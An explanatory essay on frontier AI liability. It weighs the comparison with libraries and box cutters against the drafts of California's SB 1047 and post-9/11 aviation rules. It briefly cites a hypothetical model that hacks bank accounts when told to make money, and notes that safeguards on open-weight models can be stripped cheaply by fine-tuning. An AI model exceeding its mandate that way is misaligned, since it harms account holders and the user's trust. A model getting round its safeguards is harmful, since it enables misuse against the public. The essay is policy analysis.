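# Should frontier AI answer for the harm it enables when libraries, the web and box cutters do not?

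## The argument, and the terms it depends on

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their day, and lawmakers often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build them. People use them to write software, ask about symptoms, draft letters and do research, and some will try to use them to break into computer systems or make weapons. Criminal law already applies to those people. Since at least 2023, lawmakers and scholars have argued about whether the company that built the model should also answer for the harm.

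To enable harm is to supply something that another person then uses to do harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three hypothetical cases that help show what counts. In the first, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a company releases a system without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built otherwise. Only the third is a case of enabling. An enabling-harm standard is any legal rule that puts a duty or a liability on a supplier because of harm that others may do with what it supplies.

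### The argument

The best-known objection to such a standard is that it would also cover things nobody wants to regulate that way. It became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety. Opponents told Fortune (2024) that the bill made developers fear liability for what customers did with their models.

Critics compared AI models to other technologies. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, likened a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose makers cannot guarantee that no user will ever do harm with them. He expected that if makers were liable for such harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make these products. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, chose the electric motor, which is used in blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. In Hyperdimensional's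 *SB 1047 is amended*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. Hildenbrand, in *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*, wrote that the toolmaker Stanley does not answer for an assault with a hammer.

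These are all general-purpose technologies, meaning tools or sources of information with many unrelated uses, most of them lawful. They are also dual-use, which in ordinary speech means that they have both beneficial and harmful uses, and in export law that they have both civilian and military ones. With libraries, the web and box cutters as the examples, the argument runs:

1. An enabling-harm standard makes a supplier answerable for harm that others do with what it supplies.
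2. The law must treat like cases alike.
3. Libraries, the web and box cutters also enable grave harm.
4. It would be absurd to regulate libraries, the web and box cutters in this way.
5. So lawmakers should reject the standard.

The library argument is a reductio ad absurdum, or reductio for short, which rejects a principle by showing that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* lists three sorts of unacceptable conclusion: a self-contradiction, a falsehood, and an implausible or anomalous result. The library argument ends in an implausible result, which makes it weaker than a mathematical proof by contradiction, because a person can accept an implausible result and keep the principle.

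In the encyclopedia's legal example, a man's will lets his sister take any three valuables from his estate and leaves the rest to his daughter. The estate consists of a town house, $30,000 in the bank, a share in the family business and some costume jewellery. The sister picks the house, a bracelet and a necklace. A judge would probably uphold the will but reject her reading of it, because that reading would also let her take the house, the money and the business and leave the daughter with next to nothing. Similarly, line 5 above follows from line 4 only if the standard must apply in one form to everything that enables harm. The argument as its critics usually give it does not state that assumption.

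### Cause and fault

The argument depends largely on what "enabled" means. Suppose a thief who cannot drive takes a bus across town, checks a jeweller's closing time on the shop's website, and breaks the window with a brick from a building site. Without the bus, the website or the brick, that night's theft would not have happened. In the widest sense, the bus company, the web host, the brickmaker and whoever taught the thief to read all enabled it.

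Lawyers call this the but-for test. A defendant's act passes if the victim would not have suffered the harm without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant test of factual cause in tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) and criminal law. If a standard for enabling harm used only this test, the reductio would succeed, because almost everything passes.

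Courts therefore add a second test, proximate cause, to decide whether someone's act is closely enough connected to a harm for them to answer for it. The test has no precise definition, but judges consider whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the link was a coincidence, and how directly one thing led to the other. Traditionally, a later person who freely and deliberately does the harm breaks the chain of causation, which would clear the brickmaker and perhaps an AI developer too. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend of letting a third party's misuse break the chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models, so they would have trouble arguing that misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts have nonetheless shielded manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly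 because they thought such liability would be bad for society. *Proximate Cause Explained* recounts William Prosser and W. Page Keeton's view that "responsible cause" would be a better name. If they are right, proximate cause cannot settle whether developers should answer for misuse, because a court has to decide that to apply the test.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 316, a bill on AI liability, gives the example of faulty navigation software that leads to an accident in which a pedestrian is severely injured. The software company is negligent because a reasonable company would have tested its product rigorously. The accident would not have happened without the defect, and the company could foresee that drivers would meet closed roads.

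Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add to the list. They also usually decline to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands. Some writers want an exception that would apply strict liability to frontier AI. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to housing wild animals or blasting dynamite, and Weil's *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) also favours strict liability for the creators of frontier models.

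The reductio is much stronger against strict liability than against negligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice hacks a crypto wallet, and another that makes e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer liable in both cases, and he expects virtually all courts to reject that. Even negligence has limits in ordinary commerce. He cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, for the rule that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid licences. Yet he also calls it indefensible to conclude that developers should never be liable for misuse, a view he attributes to some in the industry and illustrates with a post by Ng. Negligence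 lets a court ask what precautions were reasonable for this supplier and this danger, and for a hammer maker there are usually none worth taking.

### Three kinds of rule

The proposals involve at least three kinds of rule, though people on both sides often write as if "liability" covered them all. Liability after harm lets victims sue after an injury. A duty of care before release requires the developer to take precautions such as testing and safeguards, and a regulator may fine it for skipping them even if nobody gets hurt. A duty to disclose requires the developer to tell the public or the government what it has found and what it is doing, but lets it choose its own precautions.

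One proposal can contain all three. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) asked Congress for strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold also recommended duties to test models for capabilities that people could misuse and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove, plus duties to monitor and report harm after release. The last two kinds can differ by only a few words in a bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, a later bill would only require developers to disclose whether they had that ability.

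Line 4 of the argument looks different under each rule. If a city made its library pay for every bomb that a reader built with help from a chemistry book, the library would soon close. If the city told it to keep a few manuals behind the desk, many people would object, but the library would stay open. Hardly anyone would object if it had to publish its lending policy. An argument that rules out the first rule may therefore not rule out the other two.

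### Three replies

One reply is that the cases are not alike. In the discussion under *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant rejected a comparison between a language model and someone who publishes instructional videos, arguing that a model is more like a tutor who teaches each person individually. Ball allowed for this reply. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that AI might one day become so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible, and that a law like SB 1047 would then be among the lightest remedies. He did not think AI had become that dangerous by 2024. His disagreement with the bill's supporters was therefore partly about facts about AI, which change quickly.

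One could also deny that regulating ordinary things is absurd, since the law already regulates many of them in some respects. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, asked why AI companies should get a free pass for half a billion dollars' worth of damage when no other industry does. But some laws about ordinary things regulate the people who use them, not the companies that make them. A law restricting where people may carry a knife, for example, places no new duty on the knife's manufacturer.

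The remaining reply is to accept that the broad standard is absurd and narrow it, much as the judge did with the will. Arnold's strict liability for misuse covered a short list of extreme harms, and the statement suggested limiting liability for stolen or openly released models to the largest developers. But whoever draws the line must justify where it falls. Exempting libraries simply because they are libraries would concede the critics' point about treating like cases alike.

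### Five questions

Treating a frontier model differently from a box cutter is justified only if the two differ in a way that matters to the law. Five questions help identify possible differences.

1. How much does the thing add to what people could already do? The risk a technology adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk, and the measured gain in a user's ability is called uplift. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, in NTIA's *Public Safety*, compared AI models with search engines and other easily available sources. It found no uplift on tasks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a finding about the models of that year and no later ones.

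2. How large is the worst harm? A thief with a brick can do only so much damage. At the other extreme, a company whose model helped to kill a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, as Noema's essay points out. The threat of damages gives a company no reason to guard against the part of a loss that it could never pay, and this is the main argument for imposing duties before release where the possible harm is catastrophic.

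3. How much of its use is lawful? Ng stressed that the beneficial uses of AI models, like those of motors, vastly outnumber the harmful ones. Ramakrishnan gives the economic version of the point: a developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so if it has to pay for all of the harm it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. A simple count of uses can mislead, however, when one harmful use could outweigh a million trivial ones.

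4. What does the supplier know or intend? Courts rarely treat a harm as too remote if the defendant intended it. Short of intent, there is a wide gap between knowing that some customer somewhere will do wrong, which is true of every hardware shop, and knowing that the customer at the counter is about to. The developer of a narrow medical program can list most of the ways in which people might misuse it. For a general model the list is close to endless, although developers test for some of the worst entries.

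5. Is there a better control point than the supplier? A control point is the place where a rule applies, such as the maker, the seller, the buyer, the use or the target. Ball (2025) describes the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as a key debate in frontier AI policy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper that he co-wrote adds another option, which is to regulate the developer's procedures and activities as a whole. Howard wanted rules for high-risk uses such as healthcare and criminal justice. Arnold replied, in effect, that a person who knowingly breaks the law will not be deterred by one more liability rule, while developers have the most control over who gets a powerful system. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, took a middle position in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026): the leading labs are often best placed to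 bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The way a developer releases its model matters here too. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it gives up that power on the day of release.

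## California's SB 1047 and the objection about library books

SB 1047 would have applied its controls to AI developers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, both houses of the California Legislature had passed it by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Every version included wording meant to exclude help that people could get without a frontier model. That wording changed several times, so the strength of the library objection depends on the version.

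### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The first text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dealt with models that had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable any of four kinds of harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
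- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

A covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or one with similar performance.

The bill's central definition originally included a test of marginal risk. If people could cause a harm about as easily with a library book, a model that repeated the book had no hazardous capability on that account. The comparison was with a world that had no covered models, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. On 5 June the California Legislature changed the comparison to include covered models whose developers could give reasonable assurance that the models lacked hazardous capabilities.

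Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the comparison altogether. In the committee's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff objected that the comparison left too many harms uncovered. They gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the creator of the robot's model could just as easily have used a knife. The example is odd for a bill about $500 million losses, but the gap was real. A developer could have defended a destructive model by showing that a few determined people could have done the same damage by hand.

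Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant the comparison for information people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee's amendments therefore switched to "critical harm" that a model "caused or enabled", and excluded harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Staff called this solution imperfect because it would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for information that had come from another advanced AI before reaching the web.

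The change had another drawback, which the analysis does not mention. The new exclusion applied only to information, whereas the old comparison had applied to every kind of help. A model can also write working code or run a machine. For that kind of help, the June wording had only the word "enabled", which in its widest sense covers even a bus or a brick. The committee had fixed the wording for libraries but made the bill more open to comparisons with calculators and web browsers.

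The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), fixed some of this. A model now had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The exclusion covered information only if it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Another exclusion applied when a model was combined with other software but had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the harm.

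The bill left "materially" undefined. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill and went through its final text clause by clause, read the word as meaning a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. He argued that a developer had no problem under the bill if the attacker could have done the same thing by other means. A court might well have agreed with him, but the legislature had deleted the words that made that comparison explicit.

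### What the bill required

The final bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, also counted as a developer if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

The harms the bill covered stayed about the same size throughout 2024, although later versions added mass casualties from cyberattacks and from models acting on their own. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it. No version put a number on "mass casualties". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis from April, records complaints from both sides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill,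 wanted to remove the $500 million figure because developers would find it extremely hard to assess in testing. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm and many inconceivable ones. The bill's short list of enormous harms does not seem to support that complaint.

The developer's main duty was to take reasonable care. Before training, it had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and make sure it could shut down the copies of the model it controlled. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court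 would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with the developers of similarly powerful models. This standard is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, though the bill also required some disclosure.

The first version of the bill allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The final version kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of computing power. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fine would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those fines are small compared with a $500 million loss, though the attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

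The fines in the final bill also applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called this the most significant amendment, reported that Anthropic had requested it, and described it as a limit on when the attorney general could sue at all. The final text is less restrictive, because it attaches the condition to fines but not to injunctions (court orders to do or stop something).

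### Library books, chainsaws and bazookas

The library objection came up in an online discussion of the bill's early wording. One participant had assumed that "hazardous" covered many things found in books in California's public libraries. A defender of the bill replied with the definition and its "significantly more difficult" clause. The objector largely conceded, and did not object to the bill if it covered only what went beyond publicly available methods.

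The objector then raised the more practical problem that a user could split a plan into small tasks that each look innocent. Either the law would let a model help with all of them, or the model would have to track everything a user had asked and infer the purpose. The second is much harder to build, and the objector expected the result to be uncompetitive. This objection is better than the one about libraries because it concerns how much a developer can reasonably do, which a court applying a reasonable-care standard would have to consider.

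In the same discussion, a participant who favoured the bill said that the law forbids the sale of bazookas because of the unreasonable risk that buyers will use them to do harm. On this view, no single rule fits all tools, and someone has to find out whether a given AI product is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka. The bill proposed a way to do this. An opponent answered that laser cutters, printers and computer-controlled milling machines carry out whatever the user instructs, and that the manufacturer is not responsible if the user deliberately bypasses a safety switch. The opponent added that lawmakers normally write safety rules after people have been hurt.

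The bazooka example seriously weakens the library argument because it shows that the law already treats some tools differently based on what buyers are likely to do with them. It does not show that any existing model belongs in the same category as the bazooka. Waiting until people have been hurt is a tolerable way to learn about laser cutters, which injure people one at a time, but a poor way to learn about a weapon that kills thousands on its first use.

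Mowshowitz and Brookings also replied that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law. Brookings thought the bill largely clarified what that duty meant for frontier models. If so, the library objection would also count against existing negligence law. Libraries and toolmakers have long operated under that law without closing, so a duty of reasonable care cannot be absurd merely because it applies to them too. For AI developers, the bill mostly added paperwork: protocols, audits, incident reports and annual statements of compliance.

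### Engine makers

Shortly before the final votes, a business coalition sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*. The coalition asked them to imagine a law requiring the designer of any engine above a certain horsepower to guarantee that nobody could ever use it in an unreasonably dangerous car or other product. The designer would be automatically liable for any resulting harm, even if the engine had no defect. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng had made a similar complaint about the bill's earlier wording, saying it was practically impossible for a builder to ensure that nobody would use a model to do harm on the scale the bill described.

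The engine law in this comparison combines a guarantee with strict liability, but SB 1047 contained neither. Brookings listed "guarantee" among the common misrepresentations of the bill. The bill for a time required "reasonable assurance", which the text expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty, and the final version required reasonable care instead. Under the final wording, an engine maker would have had to check whether its largest engines posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties and, if they did, take sensible precautions. This would be pointless for nearly all engines, but it would not put anyone out of business.

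The coalition's objection about later alterations was stronger. A third party could fine-tune a model on weapons data that the original developer had never used, and the coalition asked whether a developer that could not rule this out could ever reasonably go ahead. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were similarly unsure whether a developer could keep a model safe against extensive alteration by others. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies until the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered in the first place. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4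 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

According to Brookings, committed individuals could strip the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that a developer who released a dangerous model with open weights had not taken reasonable care. The bill's final wording made this less clear. Read literally, its definition of a derivative model covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap alterations. The developer still had to test for the risks of such changes before release.

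These numbers support both sides of the argument. A developer that has published its weights has no more control over them than an engine maker has over an engine it has sold. But the engine maker supplies only one part of a car that someone else designs and builds. When a user spends $2.50 to remove a model's safeguards, almost everything the altered model can do is still the original developer's work.

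### Regulating uses instead of models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research groups fast.ai and Answer.AI, made the most developed alternative proposal before the bill existed. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the claim that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers, and can do harm only when somebody connects it to something and uses it. Howard argued that because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot rule out misuse, the only way to ensure that people don't misuse a model is to withhold the model itself and offer access only through a narrow service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

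Howard thought this remedy would do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent, because the full models would stay with a few companies and whoever managed to steal from them, who could become more powerful than any state. He preferred to regulate high-risk uses and leave development alone, as the law does with computers, pens and paper. He would also have required disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and tighter security at places such as chemical laboratories.

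The following year, Howard (2024) applied this to SB 1047 in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, recommending that lawmakers regulate systems, meaning models in use, rather than the models themselves. He later added a note saying that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the original definitions were meant for systems, and that the problems he had found came from an error in a definition. But the final bill still attached its duties to the "covered model".

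Supporters of model regulation argued that AI capabilities are unpredictable, so rules that don't require thorough testing before deployment may fail to stop dangerous models. Howard called this a non sequitur, because developing a model harms nobody until someone uses it. That is a fair objection to a ban on training, which the first text of SB 1047 included for cases where an unreasonable risk remained. The final text instead prohibited use and release, with an exception for training and testing.

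Howard's distinction is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because after its release there may be no identifiable user to regulate. Rules on medical AI work because a hospital has an address, a licence and a reason to comply. The uses SB 1047 listed were already serious crimes, so Arnold's point about deterrence applies to them. Securing laboratories and DNA printers would still help, since a poisoner needs materials as well as instructions, but it would help much less against a cyberattack.

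Howard had welcomed the European Union AI Act's rules on high-risk applications, but Mowshowitz thought the Act would slow AI down more than SB 1047 and do less to prevent critical harm. He also accepted the consequence that Howard feared most, and thought a developer should not release a model's weights until it could do so without an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Brookings called other objections misrepresentations, but it listed the choice between regulating models and regulating uses among the genuine disagreements. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse for everybody to have a dangerous model or for very few people to have a powerful one.

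### A fact in a specialist text

The public-information exclusion is easiest to judge with an example. Suppose a monograph for industrial chemists describes a step in making a lethal chemical. A few university libraries hold it, and any visitor may read it. A trained chemist would know where to look and could follow the passage, but almost nobody else would know the book exists or understand it. A man with no training asks a frontier model for help. The model supplies the step in plain language and answers his questions when his first attempts fail, and he then kills a large number of people.

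Under the bill's first version, the question would have been whether he could have done this without the model. That would have been far more difficult for him but not for a chemist, and the definition did not specify whose difficulty counted.

The June wording gives the opposite result and goes too far in accommodating the library objection. Because the book was on an open shelf, the information was "otherwise publicly accessible" and the harm fell outside the bill. A developer could have ignored the danger no matter how many untrained people its model enabled to make the weapon.

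The final wording most likely brings the case back under the bill. An ordinary person would never have found the passage in the monograph, and so could not reasonably have got the information from it. A defence lawyer would reply that "accessible" refers to getting hold of the book, which anyone could do, and that understanding it is a separate matter. The reply has some force, but if a place on an open shelf were enough, the words "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person" would add very little. The book also did not contain the model's answers to the man's questions.

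Even if the rule applied, the developer would not automatically have been liable. The attorney general would have had to show that the model materially enabled the killings and that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. A developer that had tested for this danger and built sensible safeguards would have had a good defence.

For weapons of this kind, the rule should cover such a fact. The monograph gave the method to a small number of chemists, most of whom have careers and no wish to poison anyone, while the model gave it to whoever asked. The same test can be applied to the library without any absurd result. The library lent out a book that the man could not have used, so it did not materially enable anything. People who publish or teach such methods on purpose fall under separate law, most of which arose from bomb manuals.

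The "ordinary person" test has two weaknesses, though. First, it ignores who the user was. If the poisoner had been a chemist whom the model saved an afternoon in the library, the exclusion would still not have applied, and the developer would have had to rely on the word "materially". Second, as a reader of Mowshowitz's analysis pointed out, ordinary people cannot write computer viruses, so the exclusion would protect hardly any model that is good at programming. Because many human experts can write them, the reader suggested excluding anything a human expert could supply, perhaps for cyber risks only. That change would be a mistake for chemical weapons, since it would exempt the help that the man in the example needed. The case is stronger for software, because defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws in their own systems. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has its own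 public-information exclusion, worded differently.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do.

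Newsom did not give the library objection as a reason for his veto. He did not mention public information or argue that makers of general-purpose tools should never answer for misuse. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. His complaint about high-risk settings is close to Howard's position. But a law that addressed his complaint about small models would have covered more developers than SB 1047 did.

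## Box cutters after the attacks of 11 September 2001

Box cutters come up in this argument because of 11 September 2001, when nineteen men hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. They seem to be the strongest example of a cheap tool enabling a catastrophe, although the evidence that the hijackers used them is weaker than most people assume. Hardware shops still sell box cutters, and almost none of the many new rules that governments introduced after the attacks concerned the people who make or sell blades.

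### What the hijackers carried

The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official US inquiry, reconstructed the hijackings largely from passengers' and crew members' phone calls from the planes. Flight attendants on American Airlines Flight 11 reported stabbings, a spray such as Mace and a bomb threat. Callers from United Flight 175 described much the same. Box cutters were mentioned in calls from only one plane, American Flight 77. Barbara Olson, a passenger, told her husband that the hijackers had knives and box cutters.

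The FBI collected 14 knives or parts of knives where United Flight 93 crashed in Pennsylvania, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) mentions a box-cutter type of implement and a variety of short-bladed knives from that site. The staff concluded from these finds and the hijackers' purchases that the hijackers' main weapons were knives with blades under four inches. Mohamed Atta, who led the operation, had bought two Swiss Army knives at Zurich airport in July and a Leatherman multi-tool in Florida at the end of August. Some hijackers probably had box cutters, but the plot did not depend on them.

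The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned blades of four inches or longer from the cabin. The airlines' own checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved, allowed shorter pocket knives but restricted box cutters to checked baggage. According to CBS News, an FAA spokeswoman said the box cutter restriction was an industry requirement, not a government order. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* notes that the guide did not explain how to tell a box cutter from a "pocket utility knife". Metal detectors reacted only to items with at least as much metal as a small handgun, so screeners would have missed many small pocket knives and box cutters.

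On the morning of the attacks, the airlines' own guide barred box cutters from the cabin but government rules did not, and both allowed pocket knives. In 1993, officials had rejected a ban on all knives, partly because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have lengthened queues. Douglas Laird, a former security chief at Northwest Airlines, gave a simpler reason in HeraldNet's *FAA’s exception for knives puzzling to some*, saying that a large share of men carried a little pocket knife as a tool.

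Small blades were enough to hijack planes in 2001 because the rest of the aviation security system was weak. The FAA taught crews to accommodate hijackers, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military. That doctrine rested on decades of experience with hijackers who wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. A strong man could force the cockpit door, and a single key fitted the cockpit doors of every Boeing 757 and 767. The hijackers also had a trained pilot on each plane and up to 11,400 gallons of jet fuel. They could have used their other knives instead of box cutters. Without the pilots, they could still have killed people in the cabin but could not have steered a plane into a chosen building.

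### What the new rules covered

After the attacks, the government banned short knives from the cabin too. A new agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), took over passenger screening and published a list of prohibited items that includes box cutters, ice picks, meat cleavers and sabres. In the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of November 2001, Congress also ordered stronger cockpit doors and new training to prepare crews for such threats. The old doctrine had already failed on the day of the attacks, when people on Flight 93 learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and fought back.

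These rules bind passengers, screeners and airlines. None requires manufacturers to redesign box cutters or shops to find out why customers want them. Either requirement would have achieved very little, because a hijacker could have switched to another short blade, and nearly everyone who buys a box cutter uses it to open boxes.

The victims' lawyers sued Boeing, which made the planes, rather than the maker of the box cutters. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that were harder to break open. The judge allowed these claims about enabling harm to proceed because a better door might have made a difference. Nobody could plausibly argue that a better box cutter would have done so.

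### The plan to bring small knives back

On 5 March 2013, the TSA announced that it would let passengers carry small knives again from 25 April. Blades could be up to 2.36 inches long and had to be less than half an inch wide. Box cutters would stay prohibited, as would knives that locked open or had moulded grips.

John Pistole, who ran the agency, defended the plan at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *TSA's Efforts to Advance Risk-Based Security* (2013). He argued that terrorists had turned to bombs without metal parts, and that a small knife could no longer bring down an airliner because planes now had hardened cockpit doors, passengers willing to intervene and, on many flights, armed pilots. International guidelines had allowed such knives since 2010, and more than five billion passengers had since flown under them, yet Pistole knew of no incident involving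 a small knife. Searching for knives also distracted screeners from looking for bomb parts. At Los Angeles International Airport alone, they were confiscating about 1,400 pocket knives a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*.

Flight attendants' unions objected, and 133 members of Congress asked Pistole to drop the plan. He postponed it three days before it was due to start and abandoned it on 5 June. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later criticised how the TSA had prepared the change. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2015) found that the TSA had told the head of one flight attendants' union about the plan only after developing it, in a phone call mainly about something else.

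The agency had also never tested its main claim, that screeners would find more bombs if they stopped looking for small knives. The auditors interviewed 35 screeners, and 25 did not believe the claim. Some expected they would need to open bags and measure the blades. The TSA's own assessment had rated small knives a high risk for certain kinds of attack on passengers and crew.

Pistole and the flight attendants were worried about different harms. A hardened cockpit door stops a hijacker from using the plane as a weapon, but it doesn't protect flight attendants in the cabin. Hardening a target prevents the harm its designers had in mind, and people may reasonably want another rule for the harms that remain.

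At the hearing, Pistole also said that "it is not the object per se that is dangerous" but the person who means to do harm with it. Howard makes a similar argument about AI models. Yet Pistole's own policy depended on the object, since he wanted screeners to spend less time on pocket knives and more on explosives because, of the two, only explosives could destroy a plane.

### Duties on shops

Some places regulate knife sales. In Britain, it is generally a crime to sell a knife to anyone under 18, and New York City sets the minimum age for buying a box cutter at 21. Token of Trust's *UK Knife Retailers*, a post by a company with a commercial interest in identity checks, reports that about half of the British online retailers in a series of test purchases failed to check the buyer's age at the time of sale. Those tests took place before enforcement of a stricter law began in April 2022.

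Britain has since tightened the rules again with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, given Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists stricter age checks for knives and crossbows bought online, at the sale and on delivery, and a duty on retailers to report bulk sales of bladed articles. Online sellers will have to check a passport or a UK driving licence, according to Professional Security's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 comment*. The Act also makes senior managers of online platforms personally liable if they fail to act on illegal content about knives.

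These rules are enabling-harm standards. New York regulates box cutters in this way, and Britain does the same for knives in general, although the library argument assumes that regulating box cutters like this would be absurd. An argument that rejects every duty on suppliers of ordinary tools therefore goes too far, because it would also reject these laws.

Critics of AI liability can still make a narrower version of their point, because the British duties are light and fall on shops rather than manufacturers. A shop that checks a buyer's passport and sells him one kitchen knife does not have to compensate the person he later stabs. The duties also match what a shop can find out. It can check a customer's age and notice an order for two hundred machetes, but it cannot tell which adult customers are planning a murder. Sellers of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used, face similar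 but tougher rules.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The size of the harm does not distinguish box cutters from frontier AI. The hijackers used small blades in attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people, which would count as mass casualties under SB 1047 or any similar bill. A law covering every product that played some part in a disaster of that size would also cover pocket knives.

The blade made a small, easily replaced contribution to the attack. The difficult part was flying the plane. Experts told the Commission's staff that time in a flight simulator was essential training for the hijackers who flew the planes, although anyone could get the aircraft's operating manual or buy simulator software. A model that gives a criminal only information he could easily have found elsewhere is like the box cutter, while one from which an untrained person can learn the hardest step of an attack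 is closer to the flight school. Experiments are needed to find out whether any frontier model provides that kind of training, and the answer can change with each new model.

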